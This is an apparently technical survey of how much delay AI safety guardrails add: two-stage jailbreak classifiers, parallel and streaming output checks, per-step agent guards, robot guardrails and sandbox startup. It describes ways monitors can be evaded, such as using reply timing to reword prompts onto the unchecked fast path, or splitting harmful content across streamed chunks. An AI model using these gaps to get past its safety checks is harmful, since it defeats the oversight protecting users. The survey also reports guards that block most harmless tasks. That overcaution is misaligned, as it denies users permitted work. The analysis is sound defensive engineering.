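The designer of a two-stage check decides how uncertain a case must be before it escalates. In GuardChain, LightGBM gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. The default margin is 0.15 on either side of 0.5, so the pipeline blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and escalates the rest. A wider margin can only raise the escalation rate.

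Majhi and colleagues measured the effect on jailbreak prompts disguised with swapped letters, misspellings and invisible characters. They used LightGBM and, separately, a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler and faster classifier. F1 is an accuracy score that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1:

| Margin | LightGBM: escalated | LightGBM: F1 | SVM: escalated | SVM: F1 |
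| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.35 | 6.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 7.3% | 0.39 | 12.6% | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 0.43 | 19.3% | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 0.51 | 35.9% | 0.72 |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 0.65 | 54.6% | 0.82 |

GuardChain has no slow tail like Gate's, because its GPU model is faster than LightGBM. Majhi and colleagues report only mean delays, but we can estimate the effect of a slow second stage by combining GuardChain's escalation rates with Gate's delays. With LightGBM, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.10 would raise the mean from 72 to 91 ms and P95 from about 60 ms to more than 500 ms. With the SVM and a margin of 0.35, more than half of all prompts would go to the slow second stage, so the median would also exceed 500 ms.

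The exact rates are less certain than the trend. In the study's main results, 3.8% of disguised prompts escalated at a margin of 0.15, rather than 11.3%, and F1 was 0.94 rather than 0.43. Majhi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Even with a fixed margin, the escalation rate depends on the traffic. In the main results, it was 1.9% on familiar prompts and 20.3% on attacks from sources absent from LightGBM's training data. The most extreme case was toxic-comment detection, where 99.5% of comments escalated. Only 8% of the comments were toxic, so Majhi and colleagues had lowered the decision threshold to 0.15, and a margin of 0.15 around that threshold covers every score from 0 to 0.30.

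A low escalation rate can mean that the first check is missing attacks. LightGBM scored 72% of the unfamiliar attacks so low that GuardChain allowed them without escalation. The GPU model could have caught most of these, since it reached an F1 of 0.98 when it checked every prompt, compared with 0.57 for the pipeline. The missed attacks take the fast path, so they make the latency figures look better. If escalation adds half a second, as it does in Gate, an attacker who can time the replies could also reword a prompt until it gets through quickly.

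Majhi and colleagues also trained a second small classifier to decide which prompts to escalate. On familiar prompts, it escalated only 1.1% and slightly improved F1 over a fixed margin of 0.10. On disguised prompts, it escalated just 0.4%, and F1 fell from 0.39 to 0.31. The classifier had learned from undisguised prompts when the first-stage check's confidence was reliable, and this didn't carry over to disguised ones.

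*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Sending more requests to the language model improved accuracy up to a point, after which errors increased again. The probe was more accurate than the language model on requests where the probe's score was extreme.

A designer can also use a latency budget to set a limit on how often actions escalate. If escalations are independent, the P95 of a two-action task stays on the fast path as long as no more than about 2.5% of actions escalate. For a ten-action task, the limit is about 0.5%. Sequeira and colleagues chose Agent-Sentry's thresholds of 0.33 and 0.66 to divide the range of probabilities into equal thirds, not to meet a latency budget.

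### Who waits

Escalation delays some users more than others. A request escalates because it resembles both harmless and harmful ones, so people who often send such requests may wait repeatedly.

In Agent-Sentry's tests, the shopping and GitHub agents had the highest escalation rates, at 15.0% and 4.2%. Sequeira and colleagues explain that these agents often have to act on text written by strangers, such as product listings or bug reports. Prompt injections arrive through the same kind of text, so the source of a value doesn't show whether an action is legitimate. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill from a file that contains a new account number. The user wants the payment, but both fast layers classify it as ambiguous, so it has to wait for the judge. Agent-Sentry also wrongly blocked more harmless tasks for these agents, 6.3% for shopping and 8.2% for GitHub, compared with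 0.6% for the Workspace agent.

Harmless questions on sensitive subjects have the same problem. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on legitimate security questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of these questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same job, wrongly flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 0.3% of the coding prompts. The study doesn't break down escalation rates by subject, but if harmless security questions score above the threshold more often, they probably also fall into the uncertain band more often.

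The difference is partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on harmless security questions. They consider it acceptable to flag a security question by mistake occasionally, because far more people send ordinary prompts.

The overall percentiles can hide how long such a group waits. Suppose 5% of requests come from security researchers and 60% of those escalate, compared with 4% of all other requests. The overall escalation rate is then 6.8%. With Gate's delays, the overall median is about 53 ms and the mean is 88 ms, but the researchers' median is more than 500 ms. For everyone else, P95 is only about 60 ms.

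### Probes as the first stage

A probe needs especially little extra compute as a first stage because it uses activations that the main model computes anyway, so almost all of the extra work comes from escalated requests. If the probe adds no delay and 8% of requests escalate to a second stage that takes 500 ms, the mean overhead is 40 ms, the median is zero and P95 is 500 ms.

Kramár and colleagues highlight an escalation rate of about 8% for their probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that such a combination can make fewer errors than Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the inference compute, but this comparison doesn't cover delay. Low compute use doesn't guarantee that few requests escalate, because short prompts take far less compute to process than long ones. If the escalated prompts are mostly short, 8% of requests could account for only 2% of the compute, and P95 would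 still be the delay of the second stage.

Anthropic also reports its results in terms of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers guarding Claude models against jailbreaks add 23.7% inference overhead relative to the unguarded model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a two-stage design, in which a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 selects which exchanges go to a separate small classifier. The verdict on those exchanges is based on the average of the probe's and classifier's scores. The paper presents this combination as a way to improve robustness and reduce compute.

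To convert any of these compute figures into a delay, we would need to know when the extra work happens and which requests need it. An overhead of 23.7% could come from a small classifier that runs alongside the main model on every request without delaying any of them, or from a check that uses as much compute as the main model and runs on 23.7% of requests before the user sees anything. In the second case, the median overhead is close to zero, but nearly one request in four takes about twice as long.

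## Guardrails that run in parallel with the model: OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA

A guardrail that runs in parallel with the main model can do a lot of computation without delaying the user, as long as it finishes before the model has output to show. OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA all offer software that does this. They also let developers show text or let an agent act before the guardrail finishes, which reduces the delay further but gives up some of the protection.

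### Checking the request while the model starts

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library for building agents. The *Guardrails* section of its documentation describes two ways to run an input guardrail. In blocking mode, the model starts only after the guardrail has passed the request. In parallel mode, the default, both start at once, and the agent may call tools before the guardrail finishes.

Let the guardrail take time G, and let the model take time T to produce something the application can show. A blocking check makes the user wait G + T, so its overhead is the whole of G. If the two run in parallel and the application holds the reply until both are ready, the user waits for the slower one, and the overhead is

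max(G, T) − T.

This is zero if the guardrail finishes first, and G − T otherwise. With T = 500 ms, a 300 ms check adds nothing in parallel, while a 1,500 ms check still adds a full second. Suppose 94% of checks take 300 ms and 6% take 1,500 ms:

| Overhead | Median | Mean | P95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | 300 ms | 372 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Parallel | 0 ms | 60 ms | 1,000 ms |

Running the guardrail in parallel removes the median overhead and cuts the mean by 84%, but it cuts P95 by only a third. A developer who looked only at the median would miss the latency that the guardrail still adds to some requests.

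T depends on whether the application streams the reply. If it does, T is the time to first token, the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. If the application shows only finished replies, T may be several seconds, enough to hide most slow checks. Switching to a faster model shortens T, so the same guardrail can add more overhead. With T = 200 ms, for example, the 300 ms check adds 100 ms to almost every request.

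T also varies from request to request. A long prompt slows both the model and the guardrail, so some slow checks coincide with slow model starts and add little latency. A network fault on the guardrail's side slows the check without slowing the model, so more of the delay reaches the user. As with sequential checks, how often each case happens can be measured only by timing whole requests.

NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* uses "parallel" to mean running several checks at the same time as each other, rather than alongside the model. The model may still have to wait for the slowest check.

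### Work done before the verdict

If a parallel guardrail blocks a request, the operator still pays for the tokens the model has already processed. Assuming blocked requests cost as much as the others, a guardrail that might block 1% of requests in ordinary traffic would waste at most 1% of the model bill. In an attack where it blocks half of all requests, it would waste up to half the bill.

Tool calls matter more because some can't be undone. Suppose the agent in the example makes its first tool call after 500 ms. The 300 ms checks have finished by then, but the slow 6% finish a second after the call, too late to stop an email sent in the meantime. A safer design lets the model start early but holds its tool calls until the input check passes. This still saves most of the time, because the model can read the request and plan while the check runs.

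The SDK's tool guardrails can reject a call before it runs, but they cover only function tools, which developers define themselves. OpenAI's hosted tools and the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files don't go through them. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the side effect.

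### Showing the reply before or after the check

An output guardrail can't start until there is some output to read. The safest approach is to hold the whole reply until the check passes. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library does this by default, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*. In streaming mode, the input checks still run first, but the reply streams to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI warns that forbidden content may briefly appear.

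Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models on Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks streamed replies in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode, which holds each chunk until the guardrail has scanned it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. Once a scan finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the remaining chunks, but the user keeps what has already arrived. Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as account numbers, presumably because Bedrock has already sent the text when the scan finds it.

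NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit collects 200 tokens at a time by default and checks them together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a setting called stream_first, which determines whether the user gets a chunk before or after its check:

| Software and mode | What waits for a verdict | What the user may see unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
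| OpenAI Guardrails, blocking (default) | The whole reply | Nothing |
| OpenAI Guardrails, streaming | Nothing | Text up to the point where a check fails |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | Each chunk or group of chunks | Nothing |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Nothing | Chunks sent before the scan finds a violation |
| NeMo, stream_first off | Each chunk | Nothing |
| NeMo, stream_first on (default) | Nothing | At least the whole chunk that fails |

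NVIDIA's descriptions of its default mode conflict. The configuration page shows the toolkit filling a 200-token buffer before it releases anything. *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a post on NVIDIA's developer blog, describes sending each token to the user as the model generates it and keeping a copy for checking. If the configuration page is right, a user would wait about four seconds, at 50 tokens a second, for text that still hasn't been checked.

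A small timing test in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* supports the blog's version. It measured the time to first token for 20 requests to GPT-4o. With streaming on, the median was 0.52 seconds and the longest wait was 0.93 seconds. With streaming off, they were 3.61 and 7.42 seconds. To fill a 200-token buffer in 0.52 seconds, GPT-4o would have had to write nearly 400 tokens a second, which is implausibly fast.

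NVIDIA's test doesn't measure the guardrail's overhead. The 0.52 seconds is the wait for unchecked text, because the default settings release text before the check, and the test includes no run without a guardrail. NVIDIA also didn't time the mode that holds each chunk back. OpenAI's and AWS's guides to these modes give no measured delays, but AWS customers can time their own guardrail calls with the InvocationLatency metric.

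### How large a chunk to check

When the guardrail holds each chunk until it has passed, the first text appears after

T + (c − 1) / v + G,

where T is now the time to first token, c is the number of tokens in a chunk and v is the model's speed in tokens per second. With T = 500 ms, v = 50 and a 100 ms check, the delays are:

| Chunk size | First text appears after | Checks in a 400-token reply |
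| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 0.8 s | 40 |
| 50 tokens | 1.6 s | 8 |
| 128 tokens | 3.1 s | 4 |
| 200 tokens | 4.6 s | 2 |

Except with the smallest chunks, filling the buffer takes far longer than the check, so a faster guardrail would barely reduce the delay. Agents on Amazon Bedrock use much smaller chunks, with a default interval of 50 characters, or about a dozen English tokens (AWS, *StreamingConfigurations*, 2026).

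Smaller chunks also limit how much unchecked text a user sees when the system sends text before checking it. At 50 tokens a second, a user sees a 200-token chunk and about 15 more tokens before a 300 ms check finishes, or about 75 more before a 1,500 ms check finishes. The totals are about 215 and 275 tokens. With 50-token chunks, they are about 65 and 125, so the guardrail's tail latency makes a larger relative difference.

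However, a guardrail can miss a violation if it checks too little text at once. NVIDIA says chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give better context, while with chunks of 128 the guardrail can miss violations that span more than one chunk. Even with the default settings, each check covers at most 250 tokens. If a reply gives half of a dangerous recipe at the start and the other half 400 tokens later, no check covers both halves, and each may look harmless on its own.

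A guardrail can avoid this by rereading the whole reply so far at every check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, trained a guardrail to do this after each sentence. On their own test set, it caught 55% of unsafe replies by the first sentence, 90% by the second and 96% by the fourth. WildGuard-7B, an older guardrail, caught 48%, 62% and 87%. (Some of the early misses are unavoidable, because the harmful part hasn't been written yet.)

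Frequent checks also give a guardrail more chances to stop a harmless reply. WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 0.95 on complete replies in that test set, but when it checked after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe replies at some point. SentGuard, which was trained on partial replies, flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies across five test sets.

### Checking one chunk while the model writes the next

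SentGuard delays the text shown to the user by one chunk, so it can check a finished chunk while the model writes the next one. Yu and colleagues estimated the overhead by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Each check took 36 ms on average. Pausing the model for every check adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. Overlapping the checks adds only 36 ms, for the last chunk, as long as the model writes no faster than 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 ms to write, so the checks fall behind and the overhead rises to 102.5 ms.

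*Predict, Don't React* (2026), which covers moderating text token by token, expresses the same limit as a ratio of the guardrail's time to the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token, but if it is above 1, the user receives text at the guardrail's speed instead of the model's.

The guardrail delays the end of the reply by an estimated 36 ms, but it delays the start by more. At 20 tokens a second, the first ten-token chunk is complete 450 ms after the first token, and the check adds another 36 ms, so text appears almost half a second later than it would without a guardrail. The estimate also uses the mean for every check. If 1% of checks took 500 ms instead, about 15% of replies would include at least one slow check, and the chunk being checked would arrive 464 ms later than estimated. In the middle of a reply, the reader may still have earlier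 text to read. A slow check on the first chunk would delay the whole reply, but only 1% of replies would have one.

*ADTGuard* (2026) reports measured delays for a streaming safeguard. With a 1,000-token prompt, the time to first token rose from 103.5 to 127.2 ms, including the first safety decision. Each later token took about 2.3 ms longer, so a 1,024-token reply took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. A person reading the reply as it streams might not notice, since text still appears at about 47 tokens a second, but a program that needs the complete reply waits 2.4 seconds longer, about a hundred times the delay at the first token. These figures are averages, so they don't show tail latency.

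### Voice assistants

Pauses are most noticeable in speech because the user has nothing to read while waiting. It is also harder to run input checks on speech without adding delay. Some voice models answer directly from audio, but a text guardrail needs a transcript, which OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* notes may arrive after the model has started its reply. If the transcript takes time R, a parallel check adds max(R + G, T) − T. With R = 400 ms, G = 300 ms and T = 500 ms, the check adds 200 ms, whereas it would add nothing to a typed request.

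In OpenAI's Python SDK, voice agents support only output guardrails, according to OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*. To check the user's words first, a developer can turn off automatic replies and start each reply after the check. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a ready-made version, in which a server between the application and OpenAI checks each transcript before the model answers. The user then waits for both the transcript and the check, which together take 700 ms in this example.

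Less unchecked output reaches the user in speech than in streamed text, because a model usually writes words faster than a voice can speak them. OpenAI's voice agents check the transcript every 100 characters by default, while the audio is already playing. If the model writes 200 characters a second and the voice speaks 15 (about 150 words a minute), the first check starts after half a second. When it finishes, the user has heard about two words if the check took 300 ms, or about five if it took 1,500 ms. In either case, a reader of streamed text would have seen more than 100 characters.

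Interrupting a spoken reply also means stopping its audio. WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers, clears the waiting audio automatically, but over a WebSocket connection the application has to stop playback itself.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, offers both approaches. In its streaming mode, a small portion of audio, often under 500 ms, may play before a guardrail ends the call. Its blocking mode typically adds 200 to 500 ms before the agent speaks. ElevenLabs doesn't give percentiles for these figures.

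A designer could also hold back only the beginning of each reply. If the first chunk is 50 characters, the model takes 250 ms to write it and the guardrail takes 300 ms to check it, so speech starts about 550 ms late. Those 50 characters then take more than three seconds to speak, which leaves enough time to write and check the next 100 characters even if that check takes 1,500 ms. Only a slow first check causes an audible pause. OpenAI suggests having the agent say a short phrase while a slow tool runs, and the same approach would work here. For example, if the first check hasn't finished after 700 ms, the application could play a recorded "let me look into that", which needs no check.

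## Guards that review every step of an agent or robot

The delay from checking a tool call is harder to hide than the delay from checking text. The agent has to wait for the guard at every step, because the tool can't safely run until the guard approves the call, and the agent can't plan its next step until it has the tool's result. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the expected delay for two components that take turns as the number of rounds times the sum of their mean delays. If an agent takes 4 seconds per step and its guard takes 0.5, ten steps take 45 seconds, including 5 for the guard.

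### StepGuard and Safety Sentry

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 4 billion parameters that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard reads the user's request, the list of tools, the task history and the proposed call, then writes a few sentences of analysis and a verdict of safe or unsafe. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as banking and email, that include prompt injections, each check took 599.9 ms on average. With 4.22 checks per task, the guard added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time, which implies a total of about 35 seconds. In the main tests on AgentDojo, StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as it did without a guard.

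A guard can also change how many steps a task takes. ShieldAgent-THU, an older guard in the same comparison, took 896 ms per check, about 1.5 times as long as StepGuard. But it averaged 5.86 checks per task, so its total was 5.25 seconds, more than twice StepGuard's. The whole task took almost 9 seconds longer than with StepGuard, and the guard's extra running time accounts for less than 3 of those seconds. The likely reason is needless blocking, since after each blocked call the agent has to think again and propose another, which also has to be checked. In a separate accuracy test, ShieldAgent-THU misclassified more than half of the safe actions.

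Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a guard of similar size that gives one of three answers: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse. On 277 steps from 50 test cases, the guard took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent, which used GPT-5.5. At 5.5 steps per case, the guard adds almost 9 seconds to about 21 seconds of agent time.

Chen and colleagues put this overhead at 42% of the agent's time alone, while StepGuard's 7.24% is a share of the total time, including the guard's. As shares of the total, the figures are 30% and 7%. The rest of the gap exists because Safety Sentry's checks took longer and its agent spent less time on each step.

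### Paying for an explanation

Much of the delay in both guards comes from generating text. Safety Sentry produces 78 tokens per step on average, including a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. Chen and colleagues timed Llama Guard 3 8B on the same GPU at 0.15 seconds per step. It is a larger model but produces only about 3 tokens. Its output is only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so whoever reviews a flagged action must work out what is wrong with it.

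The explanation adds 1.42 seconds per step, so whether it saves time overall depends on how often someone reads it. If it saves the reader 20 seconds each time, it reduces total time only when the guard involves a person in more than 7% of steps. A designer could largely avoid this trade-off by having the guard explain only the actions it doesn't approve. Safety Sentry's output format partly allows this, because the decision comes before the written reason. An application could run an approved action as soon as the decision appears, although it would still have to wait for the short reasoning passage that comes first. Chen and colleagues don't report how much time this would save.

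The 1.57 seconds also excludes the time the user takes to reply. At its balanced setting, Safety Sentry asked for confirmation on 5.05% of the steps it should have approved. If these mistakes are independent, a task with five safe steps has a 23% chance of at least one unnecessary question. A user who takes a minute to answer adds far more delay than all five checks together. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) similarly warns that a robot that asks for help too readily can overwhelm its operators and add latency.

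### A small share of a long task

The best argument for accepting these delays is that agents are already slow. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) reports that its agents took about 80 seconds on average for a web search with follow-up browsing and about 40 seconds for a Wikipedia lookup, while a call to a 30-billion-parameter model took 3 seconds. Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds would add about 2% to the time for the web search.

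Other designs add even less. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, on the files, programs and network connections that an agent's commands use. With 32 rules, it made a replay of recorded agent actions take 1.9% longer, although no action in the overhead tests triggered a rule. *Governed MCP* (2026) checks tool calls with a small language model in about 358 ms and argues that this delay is not a bottleneck for a single agent, because the agent's reasoning steps take seconds.

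This argument is sound for a background job with slow tools, where nobody is waiting and the operator cares about total running time. But the share depends on the agent and its tools as much as on the guard. Safety Sentry's overhead is 2% relative to a slow search and 42% relative to the agent in its own test. If StepGuard's agent and tools became three times as fast, the guard's 2.53 seconds would rise from 7% to 19% of the task's running time. A guard's latency also depends on its hardware. *Governed MCP* measured 851 to 1,142 ms for Llama Guard 3 on a desktop processor, six to eight times the 0.15 seconds that Chen and colleagues measured on a GPU.

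A small share can also be a long time, since 7.24% of a one-hour task is more than four minutes. The percentage doesn't show whether that delay is spread over hundreds of short pauses, which a user may never notice, or comes as a single four-minute pause, which would look like a crash.

### Steadier totals, more certain stalls

Suppose a guard takes 550 ms in 99% of checks and 5,550 ms in the other 1%. Its mean is 600 ms, the same as StepGuard's. Over many independent checks, the total becomes relatively more predictable, as in the long chains described earlier, because its standard deviation grows only with the square root of their number. Meanwhile, the chance of at least one slow check rises towards certainty:

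| Checks in the task | Mean total | Standard deviation, relative to the mean | Chance of a stall of over 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.4 s | 41% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 12 s | 19% | 18% |
| 100 | 60 s | 8% | 63% |
| 500 | 300 s | 4% | 99% |

A scheduler can therefore use the mean delay to predict when long tasks will finish. But a person watching the agent, or a program that gives up after 5 seconds without a response, is much more likely to encounter a disruptive delay in a long task than in a short one.

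The longest wait in a task follows a similar rule. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* notes that if F(x) is the chance that one call finishes within time x, the chance that the slowest of three independent calls does so is F(x)³. By the same reasoning, the chance that none of n sequential checks takes longer than x is F(x)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the median longest wait, which is the guard's P93 latency for a ten-step task and its P99.3 latency for a 100-step task.

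These formulas don't work for StepGuard or Safety Sentry because both papers report only mean delays. Chen and colleagues could have given a rough P95 from their 277 steps, since 14 were slower than that, but their P99 would depend on only the three slowest.

Most guards with published percentiles are fast and don't call a language model. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports the mean, median, P95 and P99 latency of its per-call checks over 10,000 repetitions, and every P99 is below 0.5 ms. But the test ran one call at a time with a simulated model, so it didn't include queues or network delays, which could lengthen the tail.

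### When checks are not alike or independent

Checks that run at the same time often slow each other down. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a check that confirms, before a call runs, that the tool is still the one the model chose and has not changed. In the first version, every call updated the same shared record. With 64 calls in progress at once, the updates interfered with each other and P95 latency reached 3,753 ms. When each call wrote its own record instead, P95 fell to 248 ms.

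With a cause like this, a task may have slow checks throughout if it runs at a busy moment and none if it runs at a quiet one. Fewer tasks are affected, but the total checking time no longer becomes steadier relative to its average as the number of steps grows. If every check within a task took the same time, but that time varied between tasks, the relative standard deviation of the total would be the same after 500 checks as after one.

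Later checks may also take longer than early ones. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, notes that the prompt at each step includes all previous steps. StepGuard reads this history too. If each step adds 500 tokens, a guard that stores no intermediate results reads 5,000 tokens of history over four steps and 410,000 over forty, which is 82 times as much. Reusing results for the unchanged part of the history, as Uber does for its policy text, removes most of this extra work. Even so, the AgentDojo average of four checks per task is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of checks, and Zheng and colleagues list longer workflows among the settings they did not test.

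A designer can reduce all these problems by checking fewer steps. One guard in *TACT-Bench* (2026) calls a language model only for tool calls that would change data. It adds an average of 0.91 model calls per episode, with a maximum of 6. If every model call took 600 ms, the average episode would wait about half a second and the worst 3.6 seconds, a gap due only to the number of calls. Agent-Sentry sends only 3.1% of actions that would change data to a language model. Not checking calls that only read data carries a risk, however, because a web request can leak a secret in its address.

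### Six guardrails for household robots

Delay is a further problem for robots because the world may change while a guard is working. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. They used 300 harmless tasks and 300 dangerous instructions disguised with five kinds of jailbreak.

Some of the guardrails check the instruction before the robot plans anything, some check the finished plan, and others check each action just before the robot carries it out. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the robot's planner. Guard time is the mean time the guardrail takes on a harmless task, excluding the planner and simulator. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of attacks ended in harm.

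| Guardrail | How it decides | Guard time per task | Attacks that ended in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Matches each action against fixed rules | 0.00 s | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard (eight versions) | One call to a fine-tuned model per check | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.6–34.1% |
| RoboGuard | Uses a language model to turn safety rules into formal logic for each scene, then checks the plan | 7.59 s | 23.9% |
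| MADRA | Has several language-model agents debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | Uses a language model to reason about every action | 22.81 s | 5.8% |

RoboSafe gives strong protection, but besides adding delay, it intercepted 91% of the harmless instructions, so the robot completed only 11% of the harmless tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. More computation didn't always improve protection. RoboGuard took at least twelve times as long as any version of Llama Guard or EMBGuard, but several of those versions let through less harm.

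Wang and colleagues also report the robot's total time per task with a guardrail, divided by its time without one. This ratio can make a guardrail look faster than it is, because blocked tasks end early. One version of EMBGuard has a ratio of 0.96, as if it sped the robot up. If a guardrail immediately blocks 10% of tasks and makes the rest 10% slower, the ratio is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, although every completed task takes longer.

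The ratio also depends on the planner, so a figure measured with one planner doesn't apply to another. When the planner changed from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboSafe's ratio rose from 4.45 to 20.40 and RoboGuard's rose from 2.77 to 15.05.

### Stopping in time

Guard time per task combines all the checks in a task and is averaged over all tasks, so it doesn't show how long each check takes. If a task has 20 checks, RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds could mean that each takes 1.14 seconds, or that 19 take 0.2 seconds and one takes 19. It also doesn't show when the guard intervenes. AgentSpec takes almost no time to check an action, but it stops a dangerous task only after the robot has finished planning and may have carried out part of the plan. On the tasks it intercepted, the robot ran for 0.51 to 1.15 times as long as it would have without a guardrail. Llama Guard takes longer to decide, but the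 text-only version that checks the instruction first stopped tasks after 0.02 to 0.06 times the running time without a guardrail.

A guard on a moving robot must return its verdict while the robot still has room to stop. A robot moving at speed v travels v × t while it waits t seconds for the verdict, then another v² / (2a) while it brakes at a constant rate a. If it moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a person 1 m in front of it, braking takes 0.25 m. That leaves 0.75 m, so the verdict must arrive within 0.75 seconds.

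A guard's mean delay can show that it is too slow for the 0.75-second limit, but not that it is fast enough. An average task would need at least 31 checks for every RoboSafe check to finish within 0.75 seconds. By Markov's inequality, the share of delays of at least d can't exceed the mean divided by d, so a check with a mean of 120 ms could still take 0.75 seconds or more up to 16% of the time. Percentiles would show how often checks run late, but Wang and colleagues don't report them. Their test ran in a simulator, so a late verdict put no real robot at risk, though they note that a check before every action may reduce how often the robot can act.

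*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes a filter that replaces unsafe robot actions with safer ones. The paper also reports average delays over 100 steps and lists latency as a limitation. The filter normally samples many candidate actions to find a safe one close to the robot's original choice. When time is short, it can instead use a single safe action directly. This was about as safe on most tasks but kept less closely to what the robot was trying to do.

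### What a guarantee would need

MLPerf Automotive, a benchmark for computers in vehicles, uses the 99.9th percentile, which still allows a guard that runs ten checks a second to be late about once every 100 seconds. Rarer late checks are hard to rule out by testing. If n independent checks all finish in time, the true rate of late checks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show at that confidence that a robot will have fewer than one late check in 1,000 hours, its developers would have to run it for about 3,000 hours without one.

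A guarantee therefore has to come from the design. One option is to bound the worst case by limiting the length of the guard's input and output and running it on dedicated hardware. StepGuard takes about 3 ms per token it writes, including the time to read its prompt. At that rate, an answer of 1,024 tokens, the maximum during the last stage of its training, would take about 3.1 seconds, five times the mean. A developer could set a lower maximum, but the guard might then run out of tokens before it reached a verdict.

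Another option is to separate fast checks from slow ones. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a design with two loops. The fast loop uses geometry to keep the robot away from obstacles at every control step. The slow loop runs about once a second and uses language models to interpret instructions and detect less obvious dangers. The fast loop can still prevent collisions when the slow loop's verdict is late. But geometry doesn't show that a bottle contains bleach, so detecting that kind of danger still depends on the slow loop.

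The robot can also have a simple fallback that needs no verdict. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the general approach, in which a complex controller acts only under certified conditions and otherwise hands over to a provably safe one. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot first falls back on a braking manoeuvre when no proposed action passes the safety check. The developers have verified this manoeuvre in advance for every state within the robot's operating limits. A timer could trigger the same manoeuvre when a verdict is late, provided the robot still has enough time to brake.

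With such a timer, a slow guard makes the robot stop more often instead of making it unsafe. If a guard checks one action a second and 1% of its verdicts are late, the robot brakes 36 times an hour. A robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* requires developers to report how often the robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides. The guarantee holds only where stopping is safe. A cleaning robot can usually stop where it is, but a car in a motorway lane may need a fallback that steers it to the side of the road first.

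## AgentBox, CARE and GuardedAct: what it costs to start a sandbox

After a guard approves a tool call, the agent may still have to wait for a sandbox to run it in. The call begins almost immediately if a sandbox is already running, which is called a warm start. Starting a new one, called a cold start, can take less than a tenth of a second or more than a minute, depending mainly on what the machine already has stored and how many other sandboxes are starting.

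### The steps of a cold start

The system first looks for a machine with enough free memory and processor time. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes how Huawei does this on its serverless platform, which runs customers' short programs on demand. The platform keeps pools of inactive containers in several sizes. The scheduler picks a container of the right size, then loads the customer's code and the packages it depends on.

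Finding a machine is usually quick, but poor placement can cause very long delays. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that creates sandboxes for training agents. With up to 12,000 requests at 20 to 25 a second, the median sandbox was ready in 5 to 7 seconds. But during one period of about two hours, around a fifth of new sandboxes failed to get a network address at the first attempt, and P99 reached 102 seconds. The developers compared two ways of placing 1,000 sandboxes. When the default scheduler put up to 65 on one machine, 254 sandboxes failed to get an address at the first attempt and P99 was 57 seconds. With at most three per machine, none failed and P99 was 8 seconds. The developers ran each method only once, one after the other, so other conditions may also have differed.

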